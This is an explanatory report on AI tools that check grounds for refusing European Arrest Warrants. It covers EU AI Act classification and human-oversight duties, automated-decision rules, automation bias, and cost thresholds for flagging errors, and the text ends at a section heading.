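# Human review and audit of AI tools that support legal decisions about individuals

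## What these tools do and how a European Arrest Warrant is decided

Courts, prosecutors and public agencies use software to check legal conditions before they make decisions about a person, such as whether a defendant is released before trial or whether one country must surrender a suspect to another. These tools provide decision support, which means they give findings or advice and a person makes the decision. Some apply rules written by people, while others use a language model, an AI system that produces text from patterns learned from large amounts of text.

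The European Arrest Warrant (EAW) is a demanding test for such a tool. In an EAW, a judicial authority in one EU state (the issuing state) asks another state (the executing state) to arrest and surrender a named individual (the requested person). The executing state has a general duty to comply and can decline only for a legal reason, called a ground for refusal. A tool that checks those grounds can fail in two ways. It can overlook a valid ground (a missed ground), so someone may go to prison abroad for acts on which another court has already passed final judgment. It can also report a ground that does not apply (a false flag), which may lead the court to refuse a sound warrant, so that a suspect escapes trial, or to spend weeks checking the flag while the requested person is in custody.

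### From issue to surrender

The warrant is based on Framework Decision 2002/584, an EU law that has applied since 1 January 2004 and replaced extradition between member states. Judicial authorities deal with each other directly, and governments have no role in the decision.

According to the European Commission's *Handbook on How to Issue and Execute a European Arrest Warrant* (2023), the issuing state must already have a national arrest decision or enforceable judgment, separate from the EAW. For a prosecution, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least 12 months in the issuing state. If a court has already sentenced the person, the sentence must be at least four months. A judge or prosecutor may issue the warrant, but a prosecutor may do so only if no minister can give them instructions in the particular case. The Commission also advises issuing authorities to consider whether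 a warrant is proportionate, given the seriousness of the offence and the likely penalty.

The issuing authority then fills in a standard form. If it knows where the person is, it sends the form straight to the executing authority. If not, a national bureau enters an alert in the Schengen Information System, a database that police and border guards across much of Europe consult.

After the arrest, the executing authority decides whether to keep the person in custody and must give them a hearing. The person has a right to an interpreter, a written translation of the warrant and a lawyer, and may appoint a second lawyer in the issuing state. If the person consents to surrender, the final decision is due within 10 days; otherwise, the authority has 60 days from the arrest, plus 30 more in exceptional cases. The executing state must surrender the person within 10 days of the final decision. If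 the person is still in custody when that period and any extension end, the state must release them.

In practice the procedure is slower, averaging 24 days in 2024 when the person consented to surrender and 57.65 days when they did not, according to the European Commission. Times vary widely between countries. The Commission's *Statistics on the practical operation of the European arrest warrant* (2025) lists about 20 days for a contested case in Romania in 2023 and 160 in Ireland.

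Missing information is a recurring problem. If the form doesn't give the executing authority enough information to decide, the authority must ask for more under Article 15(2). Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, dealt with 981 cases involving warrants in 2024. Its *European Arrest Warrant* notes that practitioners mostly came to the agency when they urgently needed further information before a hearing. A tool that reads only the form will sometimes lack a fact needed to decide whether a ground for refusal applies.

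### When the executing state must or may refuse

Articles 3, 4 and 4a of the Framework Decision list eleven grounds for refusing a warrant. The executing authority must refuse under Article 3 and may refuse under the other two. The refusal counts come from states' reports to the European Commission for 2023.

| Article | Condition for refusal | Refusals, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3(1), must | An amnesty in the executing state covers the offence, and that state had jurisdiction to prosecute it | 0 |
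| 3(2), must | A member state has finally judged the person for the same acts, and any sentence is complete, under way or no longer enforceable | 9 |
| 3(3), must | The person was below the executing state's age of criminal responsibility | 4 |
| 4(1), may | The act is not a crime in the executing state, and the offence is not on the exempt list | 54 |
| 4(2), may | The executing state is prosecuting the person for the same act | 15 |
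| 4(3), may | The executing state has decided not to prosecute or has stopped proceedings, or a final judgment in a member state bars further proceedings | 9 |
| 4(4), may | The time limit for prosecution or punishment has expired under the executing state's law, and that state has jurisdiction over the acts | 41 |
| 4(5), may | A country outside the EU has finally judged the person for the same acts, with the same proviso about the sentence as in Article 3(2) | 0 |
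| 4(6), may | The warrant is for a sentence, the person is a national or resident of the executing state or is staying there, and that state undertakes to enforce the sentence | 408 |
| 4(7), may | The offence took place at least partly in the executing state, or took place outside the issuing state and the executing state could not prosecute such an offence committed abroad | 16 |
| 4a, may | The person was absent from the trial that led to the sentence, and none of four exceptions applies | 189 |

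Article 4(1) sets out the double criminality check, which asks whether the act is a crime in both states. The executing authority skips this check for 32 listed categories of offence, including terrorism, corruption and murder, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the issuing state. The check still matters for much everyday crime. Ordinary theft is not on the list, although organised or armed robbery is, and theft and criminal damage formed the largest named group of warrants in 2023, at 2,219.

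The optional grounds are harder to put into software than the table suggests. An Article 4 ground is available only where the executing state has adopted it in national law, so the same facts can lead to different decisions in Portugal and Poland. Some national laws are also defective. In December 2025 the Commission had proceedings open against 14 states for incomplete or incorrect implementation, and in November 2026 it decided to take Austria to the EU's Court of Justice, as Voice of Vienna's *EU Takes Austria to Court Over European Arrest Warrant* (2026) reported.

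Judges also have discretion, and the Court of Justice has held that executing authorities must be able to weigh the circumstances of each case. A court may surrender someone who was absent from their trial, even when no exception applies, if it is satisfied that this does not breach their rights of defence. Software can work out whether an optional ground for refusal is available, but the judge decides whether to use it.

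The grounds for refusal are in principle exhaustive, and courts must read them strictly. In a recent case, a Romanian court sentenced a man to seven years for bringing three grams of cannabis and four MDMA pills into the country. The Court of Justice ruled in November 2026 that an alleged mismatch between sentence and offence is not enough in itself to justify refusal, according to Κωστάκη's report for the Cyprus News Agency, *Απόφαση ΔΕΕ για ευρωπαϊκό ένταλμα σύλληψης και δυσαναλογία ποινής* (2026). A language model that applies general ideas of fairness might well flag that case incorrectly.

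### The rights at stake

The Court of Justice has added to the listed grounds for refusal. It relies on Article 1(3), which preserves the duty to respect fundamental rights, to allow refusal in exceptional circumstances where surrender would create a real risk of a serious breach of those rights. So far it has accepted this for inhuman or degrading prison conditions, for an unfair trial where the issuing state's judges lack independence, and, since 2023, for private and family life together with the rights of the child. A tool built only from the text of Articles 3, 4 and 4a would miss these grounds. States reported 39 such refusals in 2023 and more in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Replies to questionnaire on quantitative information* (2026).

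In June 2026 the Court held that a state that refuses surrender because of prison conditions must make every possible effort to have the sentence served on its own territory (reported in Κωστάκη, 2026, *Απόφαση ΔΕΕ για ευρωπαϊκά εντάλματα και άρνηση εκτέλεσής τους από κράτος μέλος*).

The right to liberty is at stake long before surrender. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *European Arrest Warrant proceedings* treats even police questioning as a deprivation of liberty if the person could not leave custody for some period. The wording of a tool's questionnaire can lead to discrimination. Article 4(6) covers residents as well as nationals, so a long-settled foreigner would lose the chance to serve the sentence near home and family if the questionnaire covered only citizenship. The right to an effective remedy requires a real opportunity to challenge the decision, which is hard to use if neither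 the requested person nor their lawyer knows what the tool reported to the court.

### How many warrants lead to surrender

Member states issued 14,071 warrants in 2023 and 14,458 in 2024. In 2023, executing states reported 7,555 arrests, 7,330 new surrender proceedings, 4,367 surrenders and 1,054 refusals, or roughly one refusal for every seven proceedings opened. About 55% of the people surrendered had consented. In 2024, a larger share of arrests ended in surrender, and Article 4(6) remained the most common reason for refusal.

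That ground accounted for almost 39% of refusals in 2023. The person must still serve the sentence, but the executing state takes it over, with the issuing state's consent. The next most common ground was absence from the trial. Some refusals were not based on any of the eleven grounds. In 36 cases the issuing side had not supplied information that the executing authority asked for, and in 25 the warrant did not meet the formal requirements. The mandatory grounds produced only 13 refusals. A tool could miss all 13 and still give the right answer on mandatory grounds in more than 99% of proceedings.

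These numbers are incomplete because not every state answered every question, and the reported reasons do not add up to the total. Issuing and executing states also report different totals. Issuing states counted 5,450 surrenders in 2023, over a thousand more than executing states did. The European e-Justice Portal uses executing states' figure for 2022 (4,540 warrants executed) and issuing states' figure for 2023 (5,450), so the apparent increase of a fifth compares two different counts. Executing states' figures show a slight fall in surrenders.

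A more basic limit on judging a tool by these statistics is that they record only the grounds for refusal that authorities found and accepted. If nobody pointed out that a prosecution was out of time and the court surrendered the person, the case appears as a successful surrender.

### Rules, language models and risk scores

A rule-based system applies legal conditions that people have written as if-then rules. For Article 4(4), it would check whether the time limit has expired under the executing state's law and whether that state has jurisdiction, and report the ground only if both conditions are met. FACILEX, a research platform from the University of Bologna, works mainly this way. Such a system gives the same answer to the same inputs, and a lawyer can trace each step. It gives wrong answers when a rule is missing or out of date, or when the user enters the wrong fact.

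Language models take free text instead. Many legal products add retrieval. The software first finds legal texts or passages from the case file, and the model then writes an answer from them. One example is Lexis+ AI, a research service that the legal publisher LexisNexis launched in 2023. Retrieval gives the reader sources to check, but the search can still return the wrong judgment, or the model can misstate the right one.

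Statistical risk scores, by contrast, predict future events. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use when they decide on release before trial, combines nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record, including past failures to appear in court. It produces one score for the chance of missing a hearing and another for the chance of a new arrest, and may add a warning about violence. These predictions are based on what happened with earlier defendants who had similar records, and they cannot establish that an amnesty covers an offence or that a court has already tried the same acts. Risk scores matter here mainly because researchers have studied closely how judges respond to them.

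### CrossJustice, FACILEX and EuroLegalBot

The University of Bologna has coordinated two EU-funded projects in this area. *Introduction* (Lasagni et al., 2025), the opening chapter of a book on FACILEX, describes both. CrossJustice came first and deals more with the rights of suspects and accused people than with the warrant itself. It covers six EU directives, on matters such as interpretation, access to a lawyer and legal aid, in eleven countries. Its legal database and advisory module are free to use online. A lawyer can enter the facts of a case and get a first assessment of possible legal problems, or follow an automated chain of reasoning from rule to conclusion. Policy makers can use another function to compare national laws on a hypothetical case.

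FACILEX began in December 2022, ran for 24 months and applied the approach to cooperation between states. It covers the EAW, the European Investigation Order (a request to gather evidence in another state) and freezing and confiscation orders in nine countries: Bulgaria, Croatia, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands. These include Germany and the Netherlands, which made the most arrests under EAWs in 2023, but not Romania, which came third. The user answers a step-by-step questionnaire, the system applies its rules, and a language model rewrites the system's explanation in plain prose. Because of that last step, even this tool could explain a correct finding badly.

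The platform also contains a "harmonization index", which measures how closely the wording of national law matches that of EU law. Lasagni et al. suggest that it may help lawyers assess whether a state complies with EU law. It seems a weak guide to compliance, since two laws can share their vocabulary but differ in a single exception.

According to the European University Institute's *FACILEX* page, the platform gives legal practitioners free access to legislation and case law, along with automated advice on concrete scenarios. Such help is needed. The European Criminal Bar Association noted when it presented its own handbook that many defence lawyers handle only a handful of warrant cases (ECBA, 2026). Those lawyers are probably also the users least likely to notice a missed ground. Lasagni et al. report no error rates. They do report that stakeholders in five member states tested the platform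 at seminars and gave feedback, but such feedback is better evidence of whether people can use the tool than of whether its answers are right.

EuroLegalBot is a chatbot that covers only the European Arrest Warrant. The Court of Appeal of Venice coordinates the project with partners that include the European Public Law Organization (EPLO), and the European Commission funds it. According to EPLO's *EuroLegalBot* page, the chatbot is meant to give guidance and up-to-date information to judges, prosecutors, lawyers and law enforcement officials. Its classification under the EU's AI Act depends partly on who uses it and for what purpose. The page mentions natural language processing and a training dataset but does not specify whether the chatbot retrieves legal texts before it answers.

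The partners demonstrated the chatbot in Athens on 28 May 2026. Prosecutors, police, coast guard officers and members of the Athens bar attended, and two prosecutors spoke about practical difficulties in completing and implementing warrants (EPLO, *Presentation of an Innovative Artificial Intelligence Tool for the European Arrest Warrant*, 2026). The 24-month project began in January 2025, and its plan includes pilots with selected practitioners in Italy, Greece and France, followed by an evaluation. Neither EPLO's project page nor its account of the demonstration gives accuracy results.

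## Settling which legal duties apply

EuroLegalBot's intended users include judges, prosecutors, lawyers and police, and EU law treats these groups differently. The main statute is the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), in force since August 2024. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems and are divided between the provider, usually the organisation that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For a warrant tool, the provider might be a university and the deployer a court.

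A standalone tool is high-risk under the Act if it is an AI system, its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, and no exception applies. The provider assesses this itself before releasing the tool. A mistake matters because the Act's rules on human oversight cover only high-risk systems.

The fullest guide to classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the compliance firm Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, but none had appeared by early December. A provider that classifies a tool now should expect to recheck its reasoning.

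### When rule-based software counts as AI

Under Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions. A tool can qualify even if it doesn't adapt after release.

Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, leaves unclear whether rule-based tools count as AI. It excludes systems that automatically carry out operations under rules defined solely by people, but includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", meaning software that draws inferences from knowledge people have encoded. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition try to separate the two with examples. They exclude basic data processing under fixed instructions, such as sorting a database, but include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, because those systems drew conclusions about a patient's symptoms from knowledge that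 doctors had supplied.

A rule-based warrant checker resembles those diagnostic systems because it draws conclusions about a case from knowledge that lawyers have supplied. A tool that only adds a limitation period to a date looks more like data processing. Many tools will fall in between, and for those it is safer to assume that the Act applies, since unnecessary paperwork for the provider is less harmful than a court using a tool that lacks safeguards the law requires.

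If a tool includes a language model, there is little doubt that the rules apply. FACILEX uses one to rewrite its explanations, and a provider could not easily argue that this step is separate from the legal findings. The European Commission treats linked AI components as one system when their joint outputs materially influence a decision, so that providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting up a product.

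### Judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers

Two of the eight areas in Annex III matter for warrants. Point 8(a) covers tools that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Despite the "and", the European Commission considers either kind of help sufficient, and the tool need not recommend a decision. Help with one element of a case is enough, so a tool that only checks whether a prosecution is out of time would be covered if a judge is meant to use it.

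Prosecutors are harder to classify. The Commission generally puts them under point 6, on law enforcement, but says they may also count as judicial authorities if they are sufficiently independent. For guidance, it refers to case law on the European arrest warrant, which holds that prosecutors cannot issue these warrants if ministers can give them instructions. In 2019 the Court of Justice applied that rule to certain German prosecutors' offices, although no minister had given an instruction in those cases.

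A prosecutor's office in that position may not be a judicial authority under point 8(a). Point 6, meanwhile, lists only five uses:

- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing the risk that someone will offend, or their character or past criminal behaviour
- profiling people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crime

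Checking grounds for refusal is not on that list. On this reading, the same adviser could be high-risk in a judge's office but not in a prosecutor's, although a mistake would harm the requested person just as much. This seems to be a gap in the Act, and a public authority would do well to apply the high-risk safeguards anyway.

Point 8(a) does not cover tools for defence lawyers, because lawyers act for a party and not on behalf of the court. It can cover tools for court-appointed experts.

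A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't keep a tool out of the high-risk category if its marketing promotes the excluded use, because the European Commission considers the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation together. The published description of EuroLegalBot names judges as intended users, so the remaining question is whether the chatbot does more than retrieve information. Courts can also take on provider duties without meaning to. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report warns that an organisation may become a provider if it uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose, as a court would if it asked an ordinary chatbot to assess warrants.

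### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a tool that would otherwise be high-risk. The tool must meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
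- It performs a preparatory task for a later assessment.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Most importantly for decision support, it says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A reviewer doesn't change a tool's purpose, and human oversight is itself one of the duties that apply to high-risk tools. How people use a tool can help show that its task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot argue that a tool advising on warrants is low-risk just because a judge always makes the final decision.

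Profiling, which also rules out the exception, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, behaviour or movements. Checking a birth date against the age of criminal responsibility probably isn't profiling. Using someone's job, home and family to judge how well settled they are in the executing state, which matters for Article 4(6), could well be.

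A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasons and register the tool in an EU database, as Data Protection Report explains. No authority has to approve the reasoning in advance.

### A form checker, an adviser and a chatbot

Three versions of a warrant tool show where the lines fall. Suppose that judges will use all of them.

The form checker looks for empty boxes and missing pages in the warrant. If it follows a few fixed rules, it may not be an AI system at all. If it uses a language model to read scanned forms, it is an AI system, but the European Commission accepts that flagging incomplete forms for return can qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The form checker would probably lose that exemption if it also assessed whether the description of the offence was sufficient for the court to rule on. In a similar example, a tool that sorts incoming claims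 by type loses its exemption if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, even when court staff review the recommendation. The form checker would also lose its exemption if it were part of a larger system whose combined output influences the decision.

The ground-for-refusal adviser takes the facts of a case and reports, for example, that Article 4(4) is available because the time limit has expired. This applies law to facts, so the tool falls under point 8(a). It can't count as preparatory because it evaluates the specific case.

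A different design might be exempt. The European Commission describes a tool that a judge uses after drafting a decision, which compares the draft with the file and lists factual points that the draft seems to have missed. The Commission counts this as improving completed human work, provided that the tool doesn't suggest the answers. Under this description, the tool could point out that the draft doesn't address how long the requested person has lived in the country, but not that Article 4(6) applies. This design could catch missed grounds with a much lighter legal burden. However, Article 14 would no longer apply, even though a judge could still take an empty list as proof that nothing was missing.

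The case-law chatbot is the hardest to classify. Ordinary search by keyword or area of law is outside point 8(a). A public case-law database that takes questions in natural language and summarises the results can fall under the exception for narrow procedural tasks. But a system that analyses the facts of a case and suggests relevant precedents is high-risk, and no exception is available.

Whether a chatbot is searching or helping to interpret the law can depend on the user's question. It is searching if a judge asks for judgments on prison conditions, but helping to interpret the law if the judge pastes in the facts and asks which judgments apply. To stay exempt, the provider would have to prevent the second kind of question, which is difficult when the user can type anything. An unrestricted chatbot that a provider offers to judges is therefore probably high-risk.

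### When the duties begin

The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since August 2026.

The Act generally covers a high-risk system already in use when the rules start only if its design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, however, the European Commission gives a final compliance deadline of 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A court that buys a tool that advises on warrants in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before the Act required any human oversight.

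### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 mostly addresses the provider. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, including a suitable interface. Paragraph 2 requires that oversight aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. For a warrant adviser, such misuse might include a busy court reading only the summary.

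Paragraph 3 requires measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider can build these measures into the tool, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 sets out what the provider must enable the reviewer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the reviewer must be able to do | Example for a warrant adviser |
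| --- | --- | --- |
| 14(4)(a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that it checks the listed grounds but not prison conditions |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output | Check the file even when the tool reports no ground |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Tell whether a ground failed on the law or because a fact was missing |
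| 14(4)(d) | Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refuse surrender although the tool found no ground |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Stop using the tool after finding an obsolete rule |

Paragraph 5 requires two people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications. It doesn't apply to legal advice, so the Act doesn't require a second reviewer for a warrant.

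These clauses leave many details open, such as how many minutes a reviewer needs per case and how often a reviewer should catch a planted error. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), adds the rule of thumb that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more checking and governance the system needs. A court with one duty judge and a 10-day deadline may therefore need a better-tested tool than a court with specialists and time to spare.

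### What the court must do as deployer

Article 26 requires a court, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To the extent that the court controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. With a questionnaire tool, that means entering the facts correctly, since a clerk who records the wrong place of residence can cause a missed ground under Article 4(6).

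The court must also monitor the tool and keep its logs. If it has reason to think the tool poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider. It must normally tell people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. For law enforcement uses, data protection law allows states to limit or delay that information.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, who may be affected, the specific risks, the arrangements for human oversight, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body then reports the results to the national authority that supervises the AI market.

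Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a method for this kind of assessment. It comes from a May 2026 note that the expert Alessandro Mantelero prepared for the Commission's research directorate. The assessor gives each right its own level (low, medium, high or very high), based on the probability and severity of harm, the number of people at risk and the difficulty of repairing the damage. The method does not use numerical scores or average the levels across rights. The note is ethics advice for applicants for EU research funding and carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance.

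A court could still use the method, and its ban on averaging the ratings for different rights suits warrants well. A wrongful surrender may be rare, but it is severe and hard to undo, so the risk to liberty might be rated high. Averaging that rating with low ones for privacy and freedom of expression could hide the risk.

### When a signed decision is still automated

Data protection law limits automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows it to be "based solely on automated processing" only in limited cases. A human signature is not always enough to avoid this restriction. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Europe's data protection authorities advised in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and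 "not a token review". Under their guidance, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The GDPR covers most debt, hiring and benefits decisions. The Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) applies instead when courts and prosecutors handle personal data in criminal matters, including most surrender cases. Its Article 11 also prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Unlike the GDPR, it has no exception for consent or contracts. National or EU law can authorise such decisions, but must at least give the person a right to human intervention.

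The leading judgment on the word "solely" concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman refused a loan asked the agency for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision and the agency only supplied a number. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

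In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue from the judgment that a decision can count as automated even when the official has full power to decide otherwise, and even when the provider and deployer have met their duties under Articles 14 and 26. They also doubt that SCHUFA's scoring system is an AI system under the Act. If they are right, a simple rule-based tool could fall outside the AI Act and still produce an automated decision.

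This reasoning applies less clearly to warrants. The judgment interprets the GDPR, and extending it to Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive is an inference from the similar wording. A contested surrender also involves a hearing, a defence lawyer and a judge who gives reasons, so a court would probably not call the whole decision automated. The argument is stronger for a single finding. If the adviser reports that no ground applies and nobody looks further, the software has in effect decided that point. But a judge who nearly always agrees with the tool may still be considering each case, since the tool may usually be right.

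The Uber case of 2026 is easier. In August the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) traces the case to a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed others for low ratings. These decisions stopped the drivers from earning money through the platform, and the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in them.

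Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The fine shows that having no reviewer can be expensive, but it doesn't give courts a standard for how much review is enough. The dispute suggests that an organisation should be able to prove that a person reviewed each case.

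The UK, by contrast, has permitted significant automated decisions with safeguards since 5 February 2026, under Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, except where they involve sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards include giving people information about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

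In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that having a "human in the loop" doesn't by itself meet that standard. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs real permission to disagree and enough time to act on it. The need for time matters for warrants, where a well-informed judge may have very little. The committee's report makes recommendations to the government and doesn't change the law.

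### Who is responsible for automation bias

Article 14 is unusual in naming a specific psychological bias. It requires the provider to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think this duty falls on the wrong party. The bias arises in the deployer's workplace, and the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload, training and accountability. The provider controls little beyond the design and the instructions. A provider might decide that an on-screen warning is enough, which Laux and Ruschemeier argue would fall short of the Act's requirement for effective oversight.

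They also think over-reliance would be hard to prove. One bad decision rarely shows that a reviewer relied too much on the tool, because psychologists usually need many observations to establish a bias. A court would probably have to hear from experts, who could look at how reviewers were trained or how quickly they approved each case. The awareness duty does not apply to tools that use the Article 6(3) exception, although people can over-rely on them too.

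The Act partly answers the first complaint. Article 26(2) requires deployers to give reviewers training, authority and support, and Laux and Ruschemeier themselves think it plausible to read this as including awareness of automation bias. Article 14(3)(b) also lets the provider identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider of a warrant adviser could instruct judges to record a view before seeing the tool's answer, or limit the number of cases a reviewer handles each day. Article 26 would then oblige the court to follow these instructions. This works only if providers are willing to write demanding instructions, and their interest in selling the tool gives them a reason not to write them.

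The Commission's draft guidelines, published after the article, narrow the exception. If the final version keeps the draft's reading, a tool that evaluates a specific case will no longer count as preparatory. Providers will still assess themselves, however, and a tool that is properly exempt can still mislead its users. Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers to check the safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exception, which seems sensible and fairly easy to do. They also want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. There is still time for that, since the European standard on human oversight was under development when AESIA issued its guide in December 2025.

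Their most difficult objection is that legal decisions have no independent right answer against which to measure bias, so the outcome of one legal procedure can be tested only by another. This is a serious problem for discretionary questions, such as whether to surrender someone who was absent from their trial, but less so for many of the conditions that a warrant tool checks. Experienced lawyers can usually agree in advance on whether a limitation period has expired, or whether another court has already given final judgment on the same acts. A court can give its judges such cases, include some wrong answers from the tool, and count how many the judges catch.

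## Deciding which errors matter most

A test that counts how many of the tool's mistakes a judge catches gives every mistake equal weight. But a missed ground and a false flag harm different people, and a developer can often reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Someone has to decide how many false flags are acceptable to avoid one missed ground, and should decide before anyone builds the tool.

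Early design choices depend on which errors matter most. If a user leaves the question about residence blank, the tool can treat the blank as "no" and omit Article 4(6), which will cause missed grounds, or it can stop and ask, which will cause extra work. A developer who doesn't consider this will still choose one of these options, probably whichever is easier to program. Leaving the decision until after testing is also risky, because the provider could then pick the balance that makes the results look best.

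### Who bears the cost

A missed ground mainly harms the requested person. The campaign group Fair Trials, in *Reinforcing procedural safeguards and fundamental rights in European Arrest Warrant (‘EAW’) proceedings* (2021), says surrender can involve detention, transfer to a country where the person may know nobody and not speak the language, and perhaps the loss of a job, a home and contact with family. Its examples include a French decision to surrender someone to Germany over the theft of a video game, razor heads and toothbrushes. That case concerns proportionality, not a missed ground, but arrest and transfer work the same way for a small theft as for a murder.

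The harm is also hard to undo. Once the person is abroad, the court that missed the ground can no longer stop the surrender. Fair Trials points out that a person who gets access to the case file only after surrender gets it too late to challenge the warrant. A court in the issuing state might still recognise that another court had already judged the same acts, but the person would already have spent months in custody.

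A false flag takes up the reviewer's time and can prolong the requested person's custody. In 2023, executing states exceeded the 90-day limit for a decision in 258 cases, according to the European Commission. Delays also affect victims and their families. Eurojust describes a 2025 case in which a man suspected of murdering an infant girl in Rome was in Greece, and quick work on the warrant led to his arrest and surrender to Italy. A false flag could have delayed that case by weeks.

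If the court accepts a false flag, the harm is much greater. *Romeo Castaño v. Belgium*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2019, illustrates this. Belgian courts had refused to surrender a woman whom Spain suspected of taking part in a 1981 murder, because they feared for her fundamental rights there. The Court held that the refusal lacked a sufficient factual basis and that Belgium had failed in its duty to the victim's children to cooperate with the Spanish investigation. Unfounded refusals also weaken the mutual trust that the surrender system depends on, since each state surrenders people expecting others to do the same.

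The harm an error causes depends on the ground for refusal. When a court refuses surrender under Article 4(6), the executing state takes over the sentence, so the European Commission says the refusal does not lead to impunity. A mistaken refusal under Article 4(4), for an expired time limit, may mean that the suspect never stands trial. A tool may therefore need a different threshold for each ground.

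### The flagging rule

Suppose the tool can estimate the probability p that a ground applies in a given case. Let C_false be the cost of a false flag and C_miss the cost of a missed ground. If the tool flags the case, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

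which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold for any choice between acting and holding back. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false flag, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. In 100 cases that each have a 5% chance of containing a ground, flagging them all produces 95 false flags on average, for a total harm of 95 if each counts as 1. Flagging none misses five grounds on average, and at 19 each the total harm is also 95.

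| Cost of a miss compared with a false flag | Flag when the probability exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |

Both costs must be measured from the same baseline, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how easily people get this wrong. In the costs published with a set of German credit data, refusing a good customer costs a bank 1 and refusing a bad one costs nothing, although either refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash. A court would make a similar mistake if it counted the time spent checking false flags but not the time spent checking correct ones. C_miss should therefore be the cost of missing a ground minus the cost of checking a correct flag.

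The ratio of 19 can be calculated from smaller estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that checking any flag counts as a loss of 1 unit, a wrongful refusal as 100 and a wrongful surrender as 195. If one false flag in 100 leads to a wrongful refusal, C_false is 1 + 1 = 2. If a lawyer or judge independently notices four out of five grounds that the tool misses, the average loss from a miss is 39. A missed ground produces no flag to check, so C_miss is 39 − 1 = 38. But if judges wrongly accepted one false flag in ten, C_false would rise to 11 and the threshold to about 22%. Judges who trusted the tool that much would probably also notice fewer of its misses, which would lower the threshold, so the right threshold depends on how reviewers behave.

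### Putting a number on liberty

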